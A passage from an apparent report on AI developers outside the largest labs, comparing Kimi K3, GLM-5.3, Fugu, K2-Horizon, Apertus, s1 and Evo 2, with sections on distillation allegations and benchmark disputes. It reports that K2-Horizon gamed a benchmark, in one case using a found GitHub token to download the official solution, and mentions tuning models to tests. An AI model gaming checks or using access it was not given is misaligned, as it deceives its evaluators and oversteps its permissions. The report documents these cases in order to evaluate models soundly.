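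One of those changes was to use more and smaller experts. A typical layer of K3 has 896, of which the router picks 16 for each token, plus two that are always active. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, or 3.7 percent of the total. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process only 1.8 percent of them, which makes it harder to keep every expert in use. DeepSeek adjusted its router in small steps, but Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the distribution of the router's scores, so engineers have one less setting to tune by hand.

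Another change, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the memory that long texts require. Standard attention, and even DeepSeek's compressed version, stores something for every earlier token, so the store grows with the text. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. In the form Moonshot published in 2025, each new token updates the table as follows:

Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

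Here k is the token's key, v is its value (the information to be stored), and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the table unchanged. The first term fades the old table at a rate set by α and erases what it held under that key. The second writes the new value in its place, and β sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old. A table of fixed size must eventually lose details, so K3 uses this method in 69 of its 93 layers and a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention in the other 24. Only those 24 layers need a store that grows with the input, which helps to make K3's limit of 1 million tokens practical.

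Moonshot also changed how layers pass on their outputs. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the outputs of early layers become hard to pick out. K3's Attention Residuals let a layer give more weight to the earlier outputs that are most useful to it.

Neither the announcement nor the model card names the chips that trained K3. They describe tests on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, on the more powerful H200, and on a processor from another supplier, so Moonshot could use at least these chips. The training cost is also uncertain. If K3 trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, the number Z.ai reports for its GLM-5 model, the rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $29 million at DeepSeek's efficiency and price. Even double that would be a small part of the money Moonshot had raised. The rest had to cover staff, experiments and the chips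 that run its models for customers. Moonshot says that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that control calculations on a chip.

Axios reported that at launch K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 came first on six of 20 coding and agent tests, though two of those leads were only 0.1 and 0.2 points. It also led on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, scoring 42 to Fable 5's 35. But on 35 percent of those tasks, Fable 5's safeguards triggered a switch to a different Claude model, which may have lowered its score, according to the model card.

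Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 could make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions were unclear. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, called the scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the tests in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, but the suspicion is consistent with Moonshot's own statement that users would notice a difference.

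### Z.ai: more practice for the same base model

Z.ai also trains large models from scratch. Business Wire reports that GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, up from 355 billion in the previous generation. By the same rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice K2's. Z.ai also adopted a technique for long texts that DeepSeek, another outside developer, had published.

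Z.ai's most informative release was GLM-5.3, which appeared in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, both models have the same base and every gain came from post-training. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment on how much post-training alone can improve a model.

Z.ai mainly expanded the model's practice environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with files, tools, a task and an automatic check of the result. In a simple one, the model might have to write a single function. In a harder one, it might need hundreds of steps to fix a bug in a whole software project, where the cause lies far from the symptoms. The check scores each attempt, and the model learns from the scores by reinforcement learning, as R1 did.

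Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying that it moved from tasks resembling coding exercises toward "real units of expert work". A model that trains in only one kind of environment can learn tricks that work only there. Training across many environments favors habits that are rewarded in almost all of them, such as testing a repair before reporting it.

Long tasks also create a scheduling problem. DeepSeek's GRPO method compares a group of attempts at the same question, so it must wait for the slowest. Suppose 15 attempts take one hour each and the sixteenth takes six. If each attempt occupies one chip, the group reserves 96 chip-hours but uses only 21. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used single-rollout asynchronous optimization, which, as the name implies, learns from one attempt at a time without waiting for the others to finish.

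Moonshot AI did much the same in October with K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, still lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The two companies' gains had a similar pattern. In the table, Z.ai supplied the GLM scores. The Kimi scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

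| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to 5.3 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long command-line tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.2 to 5.3 | SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| GLM-5.2 to 5.3 | AutomationBench (business software) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 to 5.3 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13 | 67 |
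| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | AutomationBench-AA | 58 | 73 |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 47 | 52 |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | CritPt (research physics) | 23 | 25 |

Scores rose most on tasks that require a long series of actions, and much less on hard questions. Part of the reason is that a modest gain in reliability at each step can multiply a score on long tasks, even if the model has learned few new facts. If a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 94 percent of the time succeeds on 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5 percent, of tasks. At 97.5 percent per step, it succeeds on 28 percent. This is only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their errors.

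Z.ai's figures need some caution. The 50 percent improvement in the headline of TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) was on the company's own test, which may resemble its practice environments. On SWE-Marathon and one other benchmark, Z.ai had a language model inspect the solutions and removed some of the original checks against cheating, saying they rejected valid work. However, Artificial Analysis itself ran one of the tests in Z.ai's comparison, GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional work. GLM-5.3's rating was 1,769, up from 1,508 and higher than those listed for Fable 5 (1,743) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,730).

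The extra practice also made GLM-5.3 better at cyberattacks, a skill that grew faster than Z.ai expected, according to its model card. On ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai held back the weights for further safety checks.

This practice required a good base model, which Z.ai had already paid for. A newcomer with good environments and a moderate number of chips could start from GLM-5.2's weights instead of paying for its own base model, because the weights' MIT license permits almost any use.

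### Sakana AI: coordinating other companies' models

Sakana AI, founded by former Google researchers, launched its Fugu system in June 2026 in a standard version and a stronger one called Fugu Ultra. Fugu looks to the user like a single model. The company's paper *Sakana Fugu* describes it as a language model trained mainly to decide when and how to call other models. It can answer an easy request directly, but for a hard one it assembles a team from a pool of models, which can include copies of itself.

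Sakana built Fugu on two of its research projects, Trinity and the Conductor. At each turn, Trinity's very small coordinator chooses a model and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans the next step, a worker carries it out, and a verifier checks the result. This continues until the verifier accepts an answer or the turns run out.

The Conductor writes a whole plan in ordinary language. For each part of the task, it specifies what to do, which model should do it and which earlier results that model receives. A later model can therefore criticize an earlier one's work or solve the problem without seeing it, and another can merge the results. Sakana trained the Conductor with reinforcement learning that rewarded plans leading to correct final answers, so it learned which models suit which jobs without engineers having to write rules.

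The benefit of combining models depends heavily on how well a coordinator can recognize correct answers. Suppose three models each solve 60 percent of a set of problems and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right on 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 percent, of the problems. A coordinator that always recognized the correct answer would reach that score, while one that took the majority's answer would reach only 64.8 percent. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from any method.

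Sakana rates Fugu Ultra as level with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, on tests of engineering, science and reasoning. The other developers supplied their own models' scores. Where both Anthropic models had a score, Sakana used the higher one, which made the comparison harder for Fugu. Sakana also says that Fugu consistently beat Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in applications such as mechanical design and automated research. The testimonials on its page are weaker evidence. One engineer says that Fugu flagged more than twenty issues in a code review where other tools flagged about three, but the longer list may contain more false alarms.

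Sakana's Fugu depends on the models in its pool, and weak models would not produce frontier results however clever the coordinator. But if Sakana's scores are right, coordination must have added something, because Fugu matched Fable 5 and Mythos Preview using weaker models. Neither of those two was in the pool, because the public could not use them at the time. It is harder to tell how much coordination added, because Fugu may call several models many times for one request. A fair test would give the best single model in the pool the same budget for repeated attempts and checking.

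Suppliers can also cut Sakana off. The company cites the US government's export controls on Anthropic's models as proof that access can disappear suddenly, and promotes Fugu as able to replace any supplier that withdraws. That is a reasonable defense against losing one supplier, but it would not protect Sakana if the US government restricted several American developers at once, or if they all refused to serve a competitor. Open-weight models would then be the best substitutes, because nobody can withdraw them. Sakana plans to add such models, along with its own, but Fugu's quality would fall to what that smaller pool could support.

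Fugu therefore provides little evidence about whether Sakana could train a frontier model. It suggests that a small company can offer results near the frontier as long as enough good models are for sale.

### What Anthropic alleged about distillation

A developer that wants to distill a stronger model first collects prompts that require a certain skill, such as finding faults in a program. It sends them to the stronger model, saves the answers and discards any that fail a check. Then it trains its own model to reproduce what remains. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

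L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the developer's model gives to each token of the saved answer. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, but on text that demonstrates a particular skill. The developer needs no access to the stronger model's weights.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic blocks.

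| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding political topics | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

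Some of these exchanges went beyond simple distillation. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude score answers to guide reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

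Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method that leading labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, breach of its terms and the loss of safeguards. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where the alleged misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It used the allegation to argue that Chinese progress does not show that the controls have failed. The account data it describes would be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot verify what the data contain.

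None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3?

After K3's release, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for the purpose. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

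A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied sarcastically that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a world record by developing a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the reply. But July 1 was the date Fable 5 returned, after export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it in June, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Sakana's June announcement had already compared Fugu with Fable 5 and mentioned the controls. Moonshot may therefore have had some access before the withdrawal. Xia's point holds for pre-training, since nobody could have trained a model of K3's size from scratch in the few weeks after Fable 5 appeared, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of post-training.

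Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, considered K3 too good for its performance to be "explained away by distillation or anything like that", Axios reported. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has accused DeepSeek of copying, but he based it on the model's quality, not on a test. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence for the claims, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

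If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February contained 2,000 tokens, they came to about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05 percent of the text on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. Distillation on that scale cannot have supplied most of a model's general knowledge. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the main supervised stage of R1's post-training, so another 3.4 million good examples of agents at work could make a real difference at that stage. They would also have improved the skills on which K3 later did well. The alleged activity predates Fable 5, so the figures cannot show what went into K3 from that model.

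K3 could lead on a few tests even if Moonshot trained it on other models' answers. A model trained only to imitate one other model would be unlikely to surpass it, but Moonshot could have used several models and then improved K3 further with reinforcement learning. If K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, that would be only weak evidence that Moonshot deliberately trained it on Claude's answers, because the web now contains many of them and any developer that collects web pages will pick some up.

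Anthropic could run a better test, since K3's weights are public. It holds records of the answers that it believes Moonshot collected. It could produce fresh answers to similar prompts with the same version of Claude, and then measure how probable K3 finds each set:

Δ = average log-probability of the collected answers − average log-probability of the fresh answers

If K3 never trained on the collected answers, Δ should be close to zero. A clearly positive value would indicate that K3 did train on them, provided an older model that could not have seen either set showed no such difference. A value near zero would be less conclusive, because later training could have made the traces harder to detect, and if Moonshot used Claude only to score answers, Claude's own words would never have entered the training data. An independent laboratory could calculate Δ under a confidentiality agreement,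 so that Anthropic would not have to publish its users' data.

Even a positive result would not show how much the answers helped. Moonshot is best placed to show that. It could give an auditor dated copies of K3 from before and after each stage of training, with records of the data used. If a copy from before Fable 5's release performed almost as well as the finished model, Fable 5 cannot explain K3's strength. To measure the effect of Claude's answers more generally, Moonshot could repeat part of the post-training without them and compare the two models on tests new to both.

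## How far have universities and state institutes got?

Universities and state institutes depend on public budgets, donations and borrowed computing power. Unlike Moonshot and Z.ai, they have no investors expecting a return, so they can build models that nobody plans to sell. A few have set records for size or openness, but none has stayed near the frontier for long.

### Two early records, WuDao and Falcon

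In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded non-profit, presented WuDao 2.0, then the largest language model in the world. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer, according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021). Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 100 scientists had worked on the model.

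WuDao's record was for size, which is a poor guide to ability, especially in a mixture-of-experts model. ChatGPT became popular in late 2022 because OpenAI had trained a smaller model to follow instructions. WuDao's most lasting effect was probably on people's careers. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* names Jie Tang, a professor there, as the project's leader. He was also one of the founders of Z.ai.

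The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi came closer to the frontier in September 2023 with Falcon-180B. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. The institute ranked it among the three best language models, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. That ranking was generous, since the institute itself reported that Falcon only came near PaLM-2-Large, but Falcon-180B was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time.

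By the rule of thumb used for Kimi K2, Falcon-180B took more computing to train than DeepSeek-V3 did 15 months later:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3

V3 was nevertheless far better. Falcon used all its parameters on every token, and the institute could afford to train it on only about 19 tokens per parameter. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text is also cheaper to use. Falcon-180B needed at least 320 gigabytes of memory, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), while the 40-billion-parameter version needed 40 gigabytes. The institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller.

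### K2 Think and its disputed scores

The other major developer in Abu Dhabi is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which is both a university and a state project. It set up an Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. The institute's "K2" models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

In September 2025 MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 released K2 Think. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think* (2025) presented it as a 32-billion-parameter rival to much larger models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. MBZUAI had not trained the base model, which was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, describe what they added:

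1. They trained the base model on long worked solutions that another model had written. This alone brought its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) to about 79 percent.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's GRPO method, on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. The score rose to 86 percent.
3. When a user asks a question, a separate model first writes a plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and an outside model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. This raised the score to 91 percent.

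K2 Think's developers concluded that it matched or surpassed OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 in mathematics. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab disputed this. They found 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four mathematics tests, in K2 Think's training data. They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts and an outside judge while its competitors had one attempt and no judge, and that MBZUAI had run some competitors at weaker settings. ETH Zurich helps build Apertus, another public model, but anyone can check much of the criticism against MBZUAI's own figures.

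The headline score is an average over all 263 questions in the four tests, so Omni-MATH-HARD accounts for 66 percent of it. The table recalculates the average with each test weighted equally. It also includes K2 Think without the plan or the extra attempts, a version Cheng and colleagues tested but left out of their main comparison.

| Model | Average over all questions | Average with equal weight per test |
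|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think, one attempt and no plan | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Nvidia OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 68.7 | 79.8 |

With equal weights, K2 Think scores below both open models it was supposed to match. With a single attempt, it also scores below Nvidia's model of the same size, which was built on the same Qwen base. None of these figures corrects for the problems K2 Think had already seen. It was a good small model for mathematics, but it had not reached the frontier as claimed.

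MBZUAI addressed several of these complaints in the next version. *K2 Think V2* (2026), published in January, describes a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own base model, K2-V2, with test questions removed from the reinforcement learning data. MBZUAI also had Artificial Analysis test the model. The further training raised the model's score on that company's index by 4 points and cut its hallucination rate from 89 to 52 percent.

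MBZUAI was also fairly open about safety problems. The first K2 Think gave a safe response in only 47 percent of tests that asked for help with cyberattacks. V2 refused 89.5 percent of requests to write exploits. MBZUAI still labeled the risk in one category, covering privacy and physical safety, as "critical", but published the weights.

### K2-Horizon, a state institute's own large model

On September 3, 2026, the institute released K2-Horizon, a family of six models that it had trained from scratch. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, describes pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens using Nvidia H200 chips. This took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

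The family also shows how much computation a mixture of experts can save. MBZUAI trained a conventional 32-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model needed about a seventh of the computation and scored within a few points of the conventional one on every test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it solved 58.6 percent of the tasks and the conventional model solved 62.6 percent. Pre-training the conventional model took about twice as much computation as pre-training the 375-billion-parameter flagship, which scored much higher.

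Training the flagship did not go smoothly. The engineers had to rewind the run 40 times by more than 250 steps each. Most of these rewinds followed spikes in the model's error, which Moonshot says it avoided altogether with Kimi K2. The finished model was strong at using software tools and weaker at difficult science. MBZUAI supplied these scores:

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
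|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

The main comparison makes K2-Horizon look a little stronger than it is by omitting Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both already announced, and the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that K2-Horizon scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, 30 points more than its predecessor. A new Meta model scored 62 the same week and ranked third. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now lists K2-Horizon's score as 31, apparently because the company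 has since revised the index, and the median for large open-weight models as 18.

MBZUAI checked K2-Horizon's results more carefully than it had checked K2 Think's. It had another model read all 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench, and that model flagged 24 as cheating. In one, K2-Horizon accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub and downloaded the official solution. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. IQuestLab's results had the same kind of problem, but outsiders found it.

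After pre-training, K2-Horizon still depended on other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which generated most of its fine-tuning data. MBZUAI used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, and merged their weights into one model. This raised its Terminal-Bench score from 37.8 to 46.1 percent. MBZUAI then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations, which raised the score to 70.2 percent. About three-quarters of the total gain came from the demonstrations, although part of that improvement was learning the format the test requires.

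K2-Horizon stands out for how much MBZUAI published. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the promised training data were missing at launch. By November the release included 21.6 terabytes of data, 380 intermediate versions of the models, and the code for training and testing them. Other universities can use this material to study how a particular ability develops during training, which they could not do with the finished weights alone.

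### Apertus, built to be open

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They did not intend it to compete for first place. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an open and legally compliant model for the world's languages, and its training data cover more than 1,000 languages.

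The Swiss AI Initiative designed Apertus to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its developers removed personal information from the training data and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, even those that opted out after their text was collected. They also left a small share of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model would not learn to reproduce long passages exactly.

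These choices put the model at a disadvantage, because it learns from less of the web than the models of less scrupulous competitors. But they cannot account for the whole gap. Training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as V3 took. The model was a conventional network rather than a mixture of experts, its post-training was modest, and the first version did not reason at length before answering.

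In June 2026 the Apertus project released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for demonstrating distillation and compression. Apertus 1.5 added image input, reasoning and support for longer texts, and in September the Swiss company Proton began offering it in its Lumo assistant. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Such feedback is very useful for finding a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI has had it from ChatGPT since 2022.

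*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. It has still found uses. The canton of Ticino, for example, runs a version on its own computers for translation. A public office that needs to know what went into a model may care more about that than about the model's rank.

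### s1, a reasoning model from 1,000 examples

Few universities can train a model of that size. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organizations tried to find the simplest way to make an existing model reason. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics competitions and science olympiads. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers then reduced the set in three steps:

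- For quality, they removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581.
- For difficulty, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, which left 24,496.
- For diversity, they sorted the rest into subject areas and repeatedly picked an area at random, then a question from it, favoring those with long reasoning. They stopped at 1,000 examples from 50 areas.

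How the 1,000 examples were selected mattered a great deal. Choosing them at random, only for length, or only for variety lowered the score on the 2024 AIME by 13 to 23 points. Training on all 59,000 examples was hardly better than training on the selected 1,000.

The base was again an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip hours. That would cost about $14 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. Writing the 59,000 examples and testing the alternatives cost more than that.

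The other half of the method, *budget forcing*, needs no training. A reasoning model produces a special marker when it is ready to stop thinking and answer. To make it think longer, the researchers suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", and the model continued. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it reread the word and found the third. To save computation, they could also insert the marker early and force an answer. The benefit of longer thinking leveled off after about six extensions, and too many could trap the model in a loop.

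| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not published | 60.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

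s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but was well behind it in science, and behind R1 in everything. The paper's claim of exceeding o1-preview by "up to 27%" refers to the relative difference on AIME, which is 12 percentage points. The examination has only 30 questions, so the gain from budget forcing was two more correct answers.

The MATH500 scores are also less impressive than they look. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 had probably seen some popular test questions in pre-training. According to *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* in The Decoder, training methods that seemed to work on MATH500 failed on new problems. This affects the comparison with o1-preview more than the comparison between s1 and its base model, since s1 started with whatever the base model had memorized.

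Only 53.6 percent of the answers in s1's training set were correct, but the model still improved. This suggests that the examples mainly taught it to work through a problem at length and check its steps, and that it already had the mathematical knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. On this view, the ability came from Alibaba's training of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. At V3's efficiency, that would take roughly 2.8 million chip hours for the 32-billion-parameter version, and Stanford's group used seven more to train s1 from it.

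s1 owed its reasoning style to a stronger model too, and it ended slightly below Gemini on the one test they shared. A later version, s1.1, used examples from DeepSeek R1 instead, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes. A university could thus switch to a better teacher as soon as one became available, at very little expense.

### Evo 2 and the safeguards on biological models

In biology, academic and non-profit groups build some of the leading models. The best-known is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California that works with Stanford, Berkeley and Nvidia. Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next nucleotide, or letter, in a sequence. Researchers can use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to find the functional parts of a genome.

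Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes Evo 2 as the largest AI model in biology to date, trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes. The larger of its two main versions has 40 billion parameters, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, close to the total for K2-Horizon's flagship. It can process about a million nucleotides at once. Drug Discovery News reports that training took several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips in Nvidia's cloud.

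Academic groups have advantages in biology that they lack in general-purpose AI. Public databases already hold the genomes, and biologists know which predictions would be useful. The field also has no product like ChatGPT whose revenue would let one company outspend everyone else. The Arc Institute still needed Nvidia's chips and engineers, though.

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data. According to NVIDIA, they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from the data, as they had with the first Evo. They did this to keep the model from being useful to anyone who wanted to misuse such viruses, though no law required it. Users cannot switch off this safeguard as they could a filter, but because the weights are open, others may be able to undo it by training the model further.

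Few others have done anything similar. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models and found safeguards in only 3 percent. Many of the models do narrow jobs and may not need any, so the other 97 percent are not necessarily dangerous. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked instead at the most capable tools. The *International AI Safety Report* cites their findings that 23 percent of these tools had a high potential for misuse and that 61.5 percent of that group were fully open source. This result is more worrying, because safeguards would matter most for these tools.

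Biologists are expected to share their code and data so that others can check their work, and a small laboratory rarely has anyone whose job is to assess misuse. Safety rules written for companies with large language models may not apply to such a laboratory, even when its model is the best in its field.

### What they can do without a large company

A well-funded public institution can now pre-train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The table uses the same rule of thumb throughout.

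| Model | Released | Operations in pre-training | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Rented from Amazon |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Company cluster |
| Evo 2, 40B | 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Nvidia's cloud |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Swiss public supercomputer |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Shared H200 cluster |

Training compute at the frontier has grown in the meantime. If Kimi K3 took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as estimated above, it used more than eight times as much compute as K2-Horizon's flagship. The public institutions in the table have used roughly the same amount of compute for three years, though they now get much better models from it.

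Universities and state institutes may have more serious shortages than compute. Apertus had more compute than V3 but ended up far weaker. Companies also have practice environments for long tasks, feedback from millions of users, and engineers who have already trained several large models. A public institute can replace some of this by training its own model on demonstrations from a company's model, as MBZUAI did with K2-Horizon. Without those demonstrations, K2-Horizon would have needed much more reinforcement learning or expensive human work to reach the same scores.

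An ordinary university lab has neither the chips nor a base model of its own, but it can still change what others can do. s1 gave everyone a cheap way to train reasoning models, and a small group in Zurich corrected a national project's claims within days. Both relied on published weights. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped releasing theirs, MBZUAI and the Swiss could continue with their own base models, but most universities would have to start from those or from the few other fully open ones.

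## How strong were these models when others tested them?

Developers usually publish their own test results when they release a model, but outsiders have sometimes had to correct them. IQuestLab lowered its score for IQuest-Coder, and K2 Think had trained on many of the questions in its largest test. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023, provide better evidence on the strongest Chinese models. Both institutes often report a *lag*, which is how many months earlier a frontier model reached the same measured capability.

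### Turning scores into months

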